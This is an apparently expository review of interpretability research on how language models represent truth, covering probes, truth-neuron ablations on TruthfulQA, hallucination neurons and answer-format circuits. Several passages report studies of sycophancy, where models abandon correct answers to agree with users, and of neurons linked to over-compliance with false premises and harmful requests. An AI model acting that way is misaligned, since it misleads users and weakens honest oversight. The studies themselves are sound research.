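Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that there is no universal truth direction. They gave three models seven sets of questions, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic, and trained probes to predict whether each answer was correct. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5 and transferred poorly. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of general questions, were an exception, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 and good transfer.

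Azizian and colleagues then used sparse probes, which give most of the 3,584 numbers in the vector a weight of zero. For most pairs of tasks, the probes shared less than 15% of the numbers they used.

"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for these results. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, whereas two random directions in a space with this many dimensions would typically have a cosine within 0.02 of zero. Sparse probes can also exaggerate differences, because if several numbers carry the same information, each probe may keep a different one.

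The failures of transfer are harder to dismiss, but they concern whether the model's own answers are correct. An error in a long calculation may leave quite different traces from a failure to recall a name. The model could still judge statements about calculations and names in the same way.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, identify a more general problem with cosines. Activations vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along most others, so differences between probes often lie where they have no effect. Their alternative, the Mahalanobis cosine, takes this into account:

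cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B))

The matrix Σ records how much the test activations vary in each direction. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers that vary independently, with variances of 100 and 1. Two probes with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or 0.98. Both probes rank statements almost entirely by the first number, so they nearly always agree.

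Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The high figure is partly expected, because the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B classifies that data almost perfectly, a probe A that agrees with it must also do well. Still, the example shows why perpendicular directions, including those for bare and judged statements, are weak evidence of separate signals.

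### A general direction or a sum of separate ones

Ying and colleagues also have the broadest evidence for a general signal. They tested five kinds of truth:

- Definitional: "A triangle has three sides"
- Empirical: facts about the world, such as the boiling point of water
- Logical: conclusions that follow from premises
- Fictional: "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- Ethical: "I told the jury the correct information", as an example of acceptable behaviour

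In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any one kind of statement worked well on the other four. The model's size may have helped. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary evidence that consistent truth directions appear only in capable models.

The same probes failed on two kinds of lying, with AUCs of about 0.55. In the first, the model abandoned its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the second, the prompt asked for a dishonest person's statements, so the researchers counted true statements as lies. On that dataset, a probe for literal truth would score near 0 and a probe for honesty near 1, and the observed AUC was close to neither. Both datasets test whether the model says what it believes, which differs from judging whether a given statement is true.

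A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, including the one on lying. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that general truth directions exist. The result shows that one direction can separate all the data, but the model need not have a common truth signal. Suppose true and false statements about cities have activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), while true and false sums have (0, 1) and (0, −1). A city probe with weights (1, 0) is useless for sums, but a probe with weights (1, 1) classifies everything correctly, even though the two tasks share no signal.

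Azizian and colleagues got a similar result but drew the opposite conclusion. Training one probe on all seven sets of questions worked about as well as adding up seven separate probes, and only slightly worse than using the right probe for each set. They take this to mean that the separate directions hardly overlap.

Ying and colleagues tried to separate general truth directions from domain-specific ones. They found five mutually perpendicular directions that each worked across all domains. After removing these and the directions shared by only some domains, they found others that worked for a single domain. Each general direction could still be a sum of domain-specific ones, since each domain may have several.

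Their steering experiment gives some support to that possibility. They shifted activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along each direction and measured the log-probability of the correct answer to a factual question minus that of a wrong one. On average, domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 and general ones lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, changing the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5% and 7%. The general directions also included one for sycophancy, which lowered the difference the most. Ying and colleagues suggest that a probe may combine specific directions into a general one, and that only the specific ones influence the output.

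The findings can be reconciled if models check different kinds of statement in different ways and some of the results then converge in later layers. Probes trained on sums could work on facts by picking up the shared part of the signal, while other probes would fail to transfer because they rely on task-specific parts. To test this, researchers could learn a direction from sums alone and shift activations along it while the model judges statements about cities. If the judgments changed, the model would be using something that the two tasks share, which a probe trained on both tasks cannot establish.

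### Statements that are neither true nor false

A model may have no basis for calling a statement true or false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) studied this using statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings.

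Probes trained only on true and false statements classified many invented statements as true or false with high confidence, even with a procedure that let them abstain. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then trained separate probes for true, false and "neither" and combined their outputs. The combined probes worked better and transferred better between subjects. The directions for true and false were not exact opposites, and the researchers conclude that models encode truth and falsehood asymmetrically, along with a third signal.

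The asymmetry may come from adding a third class. Suppose true statements average (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and invented ones (0, 1), so that true and false are exact opposites. Subtracting the average of the other two classes from each class's own average gives the direction (1.5, −0.5) for true and (−1.5, −0.5) for false. The cosine between these directions is −0.8 rather than −1, because each probe also has to separate its class from the invented statements.

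The third signal may also just mark strange names. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) generates such names with a program that learns which letters tend to follow each other in real ones. This method does not guarantee that the names are absent from a model's training data, and the paper treats statements that use them as deliberately unfamiliar claims. A model can detect that "Staakess" is unfamiliar before it processes the claim about the place, so the signal does not require any judgement of truth.

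In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) separated familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Their familiar "neither" statements came from fiction, such as one that places Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. They retrained probes with either the fictional or the invented statements labelled true, then counted how many real truths each probe no longer accepted. If a probe accepts 200 real truths before retraining and rejects 10 of them afterwards, the retraction rate is 5%.

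Across 21 models, these rates stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word meanings. Relabelling therefore barely moved the boundary around real truths, whether or not the added statements were familiar.

The models' answers changed far more than the probes did. Dies and colleagues placed 100 "neither" statements before asking about a real one. For cities, the median model stopped accepting 51% to 53% of the true statements it had previously accepted when the added statements were invented, and 27% when they were fictional. A model's answer can therefore change with the context while a probe retrained on the corresponding labels stays almost the same. This does not show that the model's stored facts changed, because so many "neither" statements may make it less likely to call anything true.

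### Plausibility and familiarity as rivals to truth

True statements are, on average, more familiar to language models than false ones. Dies and colleagues ranked their statements by the probability that the models gave to the final name or term. True statements ranked highest on average, followed by false, fictional and invented ones. A probe that detects familiar combinations of words will therefore appear to detect truth on many datasets.

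Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, changed the wording of statements while keeping most of their meanings. They added typing errors, rearranged sentences to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is high when a model finds the text hard to predict:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

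p is the probability of each token given the tokens before it. Three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have a perplexity of 4, the same as if each had a probability of 1/4.

In ten models, true and false statements became harder to separate as perplexity rose, even when the researchers trained new probes on the altered text. The signal itself was weaker, because retraining would have fixed a probe that had only failed to adapt to new wording. It was weaker even for questions that the model answered correctly in their original form.

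This shows that the truth signal depends on familiar wording, but not that it only measures familiarity. The probes may do worse because typing errors make statements harder to understand. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own true-or-false answers lost accuracy faster than the probes did, which fits this explanation.

It is harder to rule out that truth probes detect plausibility. Probes trained on facts also classify "Frodo carried the Ring to Mordor" as true, which is false of the real world but fits what people have written. Bao and colleagues suspect that truth probes capture an overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports that in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the difference between "valid" and "invalid" verdicts on arguments runs parallel to the difference between "true" and "false" verdicts on statements. A valid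 argument can have a false conclusion, so a model that used one signal for both could easily confuse validity with truth.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) offers some evidence against the idea that the truth direction tracks popular belief. A probe was trained to separate falsehoods that people of a past era believed from statements that were false even for that era. The probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction, so the two probably measure different things, though this does not prove that they do.

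*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) concludes that researchers can tell what a probe measures only by testing it where the candidate explanations disagree. Negated facts separate truth from word association, and in the later layers the signal follows truth. To separate truth from popular belief, the most useful test would be falsehoods that many people accept. Haller and colleagues included TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and their probes distinguished its true answers from its false ones well above chance. But they trained and tested those probes on the same benchmark, so the probes may have learned what its wrong answers sound like. A stricter test would be to train a probe on sums, where popular belief plays little role, and apply it to the misconceptions.

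## Silencing candidate truth neurons

A probe can show where true and false statements separate in a model, but not which parts the model needs to tell them apart. Ablation tests that more directly. Li and colleagues, who made the claim about distinct regions, searched the feed-forward blocks and attention modules for single neurons that push a model towards correct answers, which they call "truth neurons". They then set those neurons to zero and measured how much worse the model did.

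### Questions with two answers

The questions come from the benchmark *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). It has 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and politics, which some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, which makes sense if models learn false answers by imitating human text.

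An early multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA offered one correct answer and four or five incorrect ones. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Turner and Kurzeja, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy on it without seeing the questions. Many of the incorrect answers were paraphrases of each other, so the answer that differed from the rest was a good guess.

In response, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) introduced a version with one correct and one incorrect answer per question in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. They chose each incorrect answer by hand to express the misconception, and matched it to the correct one in format and length where they could. Li and colleagues used this version, which has 790 questions, for their experiment. Their prompt contains the question, the two answers labelled A and B in random order, and an instruction to reply with only the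 letter of the correct one. Guessing would score 50%.

### Integrated gradients

To find neurons that favour correct answers, Li and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Like attribution patching, it multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by a gradient. But it averages the gradient over the whole path between two activations, where simple attribution patching uses the gradient at one point:

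Attr(n) = (n − n′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(n′ + α(n − n′))/∂n dα

Here n is the neuron's activation on the prompt, n′ is its activation on a neutral baseline input, and f is the probability of a particular answer. As α goes from 0 to 1, the activation moves from n′ to n. Li and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps.

Sundararajan and colleagues use a small example to show why the path matters. Suppose the output rises in step with the activation until both reach 1, and then stays at 1. If the activation goes from 0 to 2, the output goes from 0 to 1. The gradient at 2 is zero, so a method that uses only that gradient gives the neuron an attribution of zero. Along the path, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. The attribution is then 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the change in the output.

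This is an instance of a property called completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. If only one neuron's activation changes, its attribution equals the resulting change in output. Removing a neuron with a high attribution to the correct answer should therefore make that answer less likely, at least if the neuron's baseline activation is close to zero.

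### How a neuron qualifies

Li and colleagues calculated two attributions for each neuron on each question, one for the probability of the correct letter and one for the probability of the incorrect letter. They counted upper-case and lower-case letters together. Their measure is the difference:

D = Attr(correct) − Attr(incorrect)

They then selected neurons as follows:

1. Keep only the questions that the model answers correctly, since a model that lacks the relevant knowledge can't show how it recognises the truth.
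2. Split the data into two halves.
3. On each question in the first half, keep the neurons that exceed a set percentage of the highest value for their type of layer.
4. Keep the neurons that pass this cut-off on at least 40% of the questions.
5. On the second half, test whether each remaining neuron's average D is above zero, with a Bonferroni correction, which makes the test stricter as the number of neurons tested grows.

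Suppose that, on one question, a neuron has an attribution of 0.04 to the correct letter and −0.03 to the incorrect one. Its D is 0.04 − (−0.03) = 0.07. If the highest D on that question is 0.30, a 20% cut-off is 0.06, so the neuron passes. It would fail a 25% cut-off, which is 0.075.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers about 490 of the 790 questions correctly, so each half would hold about 245, and the neuron would have to pass on at least 98 of them. The final test divides the average D by its standard error:

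t = mean of D / (s / √N)

With an average of 0.05, a standard deviation s of 0.10 and N = 245 questions, t is about 7.8, which would remain significant after correcting for thousands of tests.

### What happened to accuracy

Li and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero in six models with between 3 and 13 billion parameters. As a control, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen neurons. They measured accuracy ten times in each condition, shuffling the order of the two answers each time.

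| Model | Cut-off | Truth neurons | Normal accuracy | Random neurons zeroed | Truth neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1% | 35 | 65.67% | 65.91% | 58.59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20% | 114 | 55.55% | 55.47% | 49.90% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 655 | 50.76% | 51.42% | 49.38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 37 | 62.15% | 62.10% | 43.31% |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 17% | 181 | 58.06% | 58.46% | 50.04% |
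| OLMo-2-13B | 20% | 75 | 61.89% | 61.85% | 49.35% |

Zeroing the truth neurons lowered accuracy significantly in every model, while zeroing random ones made almost no difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing 37 truth neurons lowered accuracy by almost 19 percentage points, although the feed-forward blocks alone contain about 459,000 neurons.

OLMo-2-7B, by contrast, scored 50.76% before the intervention, so it had almost no ability to pick the correct answer that the intervention could remove. Its score fell by 1.38 points, or about 11 questions.

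That drop is statistically significant only because the test compares ten repetitions that reorder the answers to the same 790 questions. The variation between repetitions shows how much the score depends on the order of the answers, not how much it would vary with other questions. With 1,000 reorderings, even a drop of 0.1 points, equivalent to less than one question, would be significant under the same test.

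A score based on 790 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so both of OLMo-2-7B's scores are compatible with guessing. The other five results are harder to explain by chance, because the drops would be between two and eight times their standard error even if the scores before and after silencing came from separate samples of questions.

### Tuning the cut-off

The cut-offs in the table differ because Li and colleagues adjusted them by hand. They started at 20% and changed the value until they saw a "noticeable performance difference" while the model could still follow instructions. They did this because attributions vary in scale between models, and a cut-off that is too high leaves too few neurons to have an effect, while one that is too low includes many unrelated to truth.

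But this means the researchers chose the neurons partly by whether accuracy dropped. The random sets had no such advantage, because the researchers matched them only for size. A fairer control would search through random sets, or sets selected for some other property, and could also stop when accuracy fell.

Tuning could easily account for a drop as small as OLMo-2-7B's, but it is a poor explanation for the larger ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, scores varied by only about one point across random sets of zeroed neurons. A search through many such sets might therefore find one that lowers the score by two or three points, but it is very unlikely to find one that lowers it by 19.

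A more basic weakness of the random control is that it can't show whether the selected neurons matter because of truth. Most neurons have very little effect on any particular answer, so if silencing the selected neurons has a larger effect than silencing a random set, that shows only that they matter for this task, which their high attributions already implied. For Qwen2.5-3B, the cut-off had to be just 1% of the highest attribution, and still only 35 neurons passed. Nearly all its neurons therefore fell below that level on most questions, which suggests that a few neurons have an outsized influence, and these could matter for many tasks.

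### What the subtraction removes

To separate neurons that support truth from those that support any answer, Li and colleagues subtract the attribution to the incorrect answer. With two options, this separates the two groups less well than it seems to.

This is because integrated gradients are linear, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, so the attribution to a sum of two outputs is the sum of the two attributions. If a model always replies with A or B, the two probabilities add up to one. No neuron can change that total, so each neuron's two attributions must add up to zero. A neuron with 0.04 for the correct letter would have −0.04 for the incorrect one, and D would be 0.08, twice the first number. Doubling every neuron's score also doubles the cut-off, so the same neurons pass.

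In the earlier example, the attributions were 0.04 and −0.03, so the neuron raises the combined probability of the two letters by 0.01. The subtraction usefully excludes neurons that merely make the model reply with a letter, since one that raised the probability of both letters by 0.05 would have a D of zero. But among neurons that help the model choose between the letters, the subtraction can't distinguish those that register truth from those with other roles.

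Shuffling the answers helps rule out neurons that merely favour one letter. A neuron that always favours A has a positive D when the correct answer is A and a negative D when it is B, so its average over many questions should be close to zero. However, keeping only correctly answered questions partly undoes this protection. In the extreme case of a model that always replies "A", the only questions kept are those whose correct answer is A. A neuron that favours A would then have a positive D on every one of them and would pass as a truth neuron.

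A model like this scores 50%, which is close to OLMo-2-7B's score. Accuracy alone therefore can't rule out that some of OLMo-2-7B's 655 neurons favour a letter. This should be a smaller problem in the models that score well above 50%.

Dropping the wrong answers also hides the difference between a neuron that supports the truth and one that strengthens whichever option is ahead, because the model prefers the correct option on every remaining question. The discarded questions could have revealed this difference. When the model is about to choose the false answer, a truth neuron should still push towards the true one, whereas a neuron that strengthens the leading option would push towards the false one.

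Even across all the questions, with the answer letters perfectly balanced, many neurons would favour the correct option without judging truth, because they help the model read the question, recall the right fact or link an answer to its letter. These abilities all help the model choose correctly, whatever the order of the options.

### Chance and below chance

Three of the models that normally score well above 50% scored within a point of 50% after their truth neurons were silenced. We would expect this result from a model that can no longer distinguish true answers from false ones, but equally from one that no longer processes the answers or always picks the same letter.

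Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.31%, which neither kind of failure explains. If it still replied with a letter each time, it must have chosen the false answer more often than the true one. TruthfulQA's false answers express popular misconceptions, so a model that could still understand the text but no longer rejected those misconceptions might well score below 50%. Replies in the wrong format could also lower the score if they counted as errors, but Li and colleagues chose the cut-offs to preserve instruction-following.

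Llama's results on other benchmarks suggest that it could still understand the questions. After the intervention, it scored 62% on a two-option quiz about general knowledge and 54% on a four-option test of academic subjects. It lost between seven and eight points on each, compared with nearly 19 on TruthfulQA. This gap is the strongest sign in the experiment that a set of neurons contributes more to some tasks than to others.

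It still isn't clear what the neurons contribute. Evans and colleagues write that TruthfulQA scores depend on both background knowledge and a "truthful orientation", which training can strengthen. The neurons might support that orientation, for example by making the model less likely to repeat what people commonly say. That role would be related to truth, but narrower than a system for judging whether statements are true.

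They might also respond to how the answers sound. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six superficial features of the answers in the two-option version, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. Without seeing any questions, it picked out correct answers with 68.9% accuracy, higher than the normal score of any of the six models, although it benefited from training on similar pairs.

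Most of the information came from negation. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. When the question contains a misconception, "No" is often the right reply. A neuron that favours answers beginning with "No" would push the model towards the correct option on many questions, and zeroing it would lower accuracy more on TruthfulQA than on other benchmarks.

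A trained classifier can use these cues, but the models may not rely on them. Namjoo and colleagues also removed the pairs that contributed most to the pattern. On the remaining 476 pairs, their classifier did barely better than chance, but the ranking of 14 open models stayed largely the same, so differences between models don't come mainly from style. Repeating Li and colleagues' experiment on these 476 pairs would show how much of Llama's drop remains.

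### Other benchmarks

Li and colleagues give several reasons for thinking that the neurons represent truthfulness in general. Most importantly, they found the neurons using only TruthfulQA, yet zeroing them also affects performance on two other datasets, TriviaQA and MMLU. TriviaQA is a set of general-knowledge questions, which the researchers turned into a two-option test by asking GPT-4.1 for a plausible false answer to each one. MMLU has four-option questions on 57 subjects, so guessing scores 25%.

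| Model | TriviaQA, normal | TriviaQA, neurons zeroed | MMLU, normal | MMLU, neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.51% | 62.90% | 62.10% | 62.70% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.60% | 55.16% | 51.87% | 44.54% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 60.07% | 59.46% | 50.81% | 28.13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.15% | 62.41% | 61.29% | 53.85% |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 63.39% | 52.09% | 45.21% | 44.73% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 59.09% | 49.88% | 58.68% | 55.73% |

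Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 comparisons, so the neurons affect more than the questions in TruthfulQA. This counts against the idea that each neuron stores a single fact. But three of the 11 drops are smaller than one point, and Li and colleagues report no results for silencing random neurons on these two datasets.

The losses also vary between benchmarks in a way that would be unexpected if the neurons were a general truth mechanism. Mistral-Nemo lost 11.3 points on TriviaQA but only 0.5 on MMLU, and OLMo-2-13B lost 9.2 on TriviaQA and 3.0 on MMLU. The TriviaQA prompt has almost the same wording as the TruthfulQA prompt, and both offer one correct and one incorrect answer, labelled A and B. In these two models, the neurons may partly support choosing between answers in this format, rather than judging truth on any subject.

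OLMo-2-7B shows the reverse. Its MMLU score fell by more than 22 points, nearly to chance, while its scores on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA hardly changed. If the 655 neurons were its truth mechanism, its accuracy on trivia questions would probably have fallen too. Damage to something that MMLU needs, such as choosing among four letters, would explain the result better.

All three benchmarks require the model to read a question, draw on what it knows and reply with the letter of the correct answer, so even consistent drops in performance would show only that the models use these neurons, not that the neurons are selective for truth. Testing selectivity would also require questions in the same format whose answers do not depend on facts about the world, such as which of the two answers is longer, and the experiment does not include any.

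### Categories and layers

On average, zeroing the neurons reduced the probability of the correct answer by 22% of its original value. Li and colleagues also checked whether the effect was limited to certain subjects, and found that roughly similar shares of questions in each TruthfulQA category showed a reduction.

This shows that the neurons are not devoted to one subject. It doesn't favour truth over general ability, because damage to reading or to the use of answer letters would also affect every category. The measure can also register a change unrelated to the choice. Suppose the probabilities of the two letters are 0.60 and 0.30, and the intervention cuts both by 22%, to about 0.47 and 0.23. The model is less likely to reply with a letter, but it still prefers the same one.

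The effect was weaker for questions that ask the model to identify a famous person from a description, and stronger for similar questions about places. Li and colleagues suggest that facts about particular people are stored separately from general truthfulness. It isn't obvious why facts about cities and landmarks would be stored differently from facts about people.

Finally, Li and colleagues point out that the truth neurons cluster in the middle layers, with smaller groups in later ones, which they note agrees with earlier research on truth signals. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) similarly reports that the feed-forward units that best predicted truthfulness were mostly in the middle and final layers.

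The agreement makes it more plausible that the method found neurons involved in answering. But being in middle-to-late layers doesn't distinguish truth neurons from others, because in the study of 46 tasks, the neurons that mattered most for arithmetic, physical reasoning and social reasoning were also mostly in those layers.

### Neurons that predict hallucination

In a similar project, *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons associated with hallucination, meaning plausible but false or unsupported text. They sampled ten answers to each of many TriviaQA questions and kept only 1,000 questions that the model got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time. This excluded questions on which the model sometimes guessed correctly.

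For each MLP neuron, they measured the size of its contribution while the model wrote the answer itself, leaving aside filler such as "The answer is":

contribution = |output of the neuron| / |output of the whole feed-forward block|

If a neuron adds a vector of length 0.02 and the block's total output has length 2, the neuron's contribution is 0.01. A sparse linear probe was then trained to recognise hallucinated answers from these contributions. The neurons that kept a positive weight in the probe are the "H-Neurons", which made up less than 0.1% of the neurons in each of the six models.

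| | Truth neurons | H-Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose between two given answers | Answer a question freely |
| Contrast | Correct and incorrect option for the same question | Questions always answered correctly and questions always answered wrongly |
| Basis for selection | Effect on the probability of each option | Size of contribution, if it predicts hallucination |
| Tuning | Until accuracy dropped noticeably | For good prediction and good accuracy after suppression |
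| Intervention | Set to zero | Multiply by a factor from 0 to 3 |

The difference in tuning matters because Li and colleagues chose their settings by looking for a drop in the same score that they then reported as their result. Gao and colleagues chose theirs partly to keep the model's TriviaQA performance intact when the neurons were suppressed, which was meant to avoid including neurons that the model needs for language in general.

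On new TriviaQA questions, classifiers using H-Neurons recognised hallucinations with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of randomly chosen neurons. They also did better than the random-neuron classifiers on biomedical questions. On questions about things that don't exist, they did better in five of the six models, but the H-Neuron classifier for Llama-3.1-8B was right only 43% of the time.

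Gao and colleagues then tested whether changing the neurons affected more than factual errors. Strengthening them generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading passages, abandon correct answers when a user expressed doubt and comply with harmful requests. The trend was not smooth in every model. They conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user even when doing so means being untruthful or unsafe.

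The researchers could reach that conclusion only because they tested tasks beyond the one used to find the neurons. If they had measured only wrong answers to factual questions, "hallucination neurons" would have seemed an adequate description. Li and colleagues' neurons could also have a broader role, but no comparable test exists for them.

Later experiments have found weaker effects. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, set nine such neurons to zero in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so less than half of the drop was specific to the selected neurons. The drop is also odd because suppressing neurons that promote false answers should raise accuracy, if it has any effect.

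Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found an even smaller effect. Zeroing the neurons in three models changed the hallucination rate by only 0.2 percentage points, which was not significant. They also trained classifiers on six kinds of task in five models, including trivia, law, moral judgements and faults in computer code. The average AUC was 0.78 on the task used for training but only 0.56 on the others. Some of this gap may come from differences in format, since the tasks ranged from open questions to classifying code.

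Cavus and colleagues also repeated the selection separately on trivia and biomedical questions and compared the resulting neurons. They found ten neurons with the trivia questions and eight with the biomedical ones. Four neurons were in both sets, far more than chance would produce. A third set, from questions people had typed into a search engine, shared one neuron with the trivia set and none with the biomedical set.

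They also found that the activations of 19 of the 22 selected neurons correlated strongly with those of neurons outside the set. A sparse probe may keep only one of several correlated neurons, so a neuron left out of the set may still carry information. Integrated gradients don't leave out correlated neurons in this way, so the same comparison would be more informative for truth neurons. Li and colleagues selected their truth neurons using TruthfulQA alone. Selecting a second set using TriviaQA and counting the neurons that appear in both sets would test more directly whether the same neurons are involved in both datasets.

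## Separating judgement from recall and from the answer format

To tell whether a part of a model recalls facts, judges statements or merely produces the word "True", researchers can compare the parts the model uses for related tasks. They can keep the content and change the answer format, for example from "true or false" to a rating from 1 to 5, or keep the format and change the task.

Four prompts show how this works:

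| Prompt | Recall where Paris is | Judge the text | Produce "True" or "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in | Yes | No | No |
| "Paris is in Japan." True or false? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Paris is in Japan." How accurate is this, from 1 to 5? | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Paris are in Japan." True or false: this sentence is grammatical. | No | Yes | Yes |

If the model needs a part to answer both questions about accuracy, but not to answer the grammar question or complete the unfinished sentence, that part would be a good candidate for a system that judges truth. If the model also needs the part for the grammar question, the part may assess text in general, or it may only handle the words "True" and "False". The rating prompt distinguishes these two possibilities because it requires a judgement but neither word.

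### How models choose an answer letter

Multiple-choice questions add a step, because the model has to convert its answer into a letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) isolates this step with a task called Colors. A typical prompt reads "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" and lists four colours labelled A to D. The prompt contains the answer, and every model in the study could name the colour when it replied in words, so a wrong letter reflects a problem with the format rather than a lack of knowledge.

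To find where the model chooses the letter, they ran the same question with the correct colour once as option A and once as option B. They then copied the vector at the final token from one run into the other, one layer at a time. In Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, copying the vector from layer 24 switched the answer. The same layer was decisive on HellaSwag, a harder benchmark in which the model picks the best continuation of a text, and a single attention head in that layer produced most of the effect there.

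Later layers raise the score of the chosen letter. In each of these layers, between one and four of the 32 heads noticeably affected the letters' scores, while the feed-forward blocks mostly raised the scores of all the letters together. When the options had the unusual labels Q, Z, R and X, Olmo at first favoured the letters A to D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the right ones only at layer 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may register the position of the chosen option and layer 29 its label.

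Layer 24 does the same job whether the model is copying a colour or picking a plausible ending, so it probably isn't where the model works out which answer is right. But disabling the head in that layer could still ruin a model's score on a benchmark of factual questions. This is a concern for the truth neurons that Li and colleagues found using questions with answers A and B. An easy check would be to silence those neurons while the model does the Colors task. If accuracy fell there too, the neurons would be doing something other than judging truth, since the task requires no knowledge beyond the prompt.

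Olmo also seems to learn this skill separately from the knowledge that harder questions require. Between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, its base version went from near-random to almost perfect on Colors, while it still did poorly on the other benchmarks.

### One judgement in two formats

Feldhus and colleagues apply the same idea to judgements, asking why a model's verdict on a text can change with the answer format. Gemma-3-12B, for example, rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

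They studied five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters: two from Google's Gemma-3 family, two from Qwen2.5, and Llama-3.1-8B. The models made five kinds of judgement:

- whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA)
- whether one statement follows from another (MultiNLI)
- whether two sentences mean the same (STS-B)
- whether a response is helpful (RewardBench)
- whether a review is positive (Yelp)

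None of these requires the model to decide whether a statement about the world is true, although judging whether a response is helpful may sometimes involve doing so.

For each kind of judgement, Feldhus and colleagues used one prompt to request a rating from 1 to 5 and another to request a label such as "Yes" or "No", with the same texts in both. They then traced a circuit for each prompt with a version of attribution patching that scores connections between parts of the model, including connections from one token to another. The method needs pairs of texts with opposite labels and the same number of tokens, such as a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence.

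For ratings, they measured the effect of each connection on the expected rating:

EV = Σ r × P(r)

Here P(r) is the probability that the model gives the rating r. If 4 and 5 each have a probability of 0.5, the expected rating is 4.5.

They call the parts that appear in both circuits the "Latent Evaluator", because these parts contribute regardless of which answer format the prompt requests. They call the parts that appear in only one circuit the "Task Formatters", and believe these parts translate a finished judgement into a number or a word.

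They tested each circuit much as Hanna and colleagues did, by measuring how much of the difference in expected rating between two paired texts the circuit restored. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, at most 200 connections recovered nearly the whole difference. Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidate connections for the grammar task, so these circuits are very sparse. The four exceptions were Gemma-3-12B's judgements of reviews and responses, where recovery stayed near zero, and Llama's judgements of reviews and of whether one statement follows from another.

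The circuits for different judgements also overlap. In Gemma-3-12B, the circuits for grammar and for whether one statement follows from another share 61% of their parts, and those for grammar and helpfulness share 49%. The overlap in individual connections is smaller, between 16% and 42% depending on the pair of tasks, but still well above the few percent expected by chance. Some of the overlap may be unrelated to judging, since Hanna and colleagues found every feed-forward block in all their circuits, including those for tasks that involve no judgement.

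The Latent Evaluator is also rather coarse. In Llama-3.1-8B, the version that Feldhus and colleagues later removed consists of eight of the model's 32 feed-forward blocks and no attention heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, it consists of nine of the 28 feed-forward blocks and one attention head. Such a large part of a network probably does other things besides evaluate.

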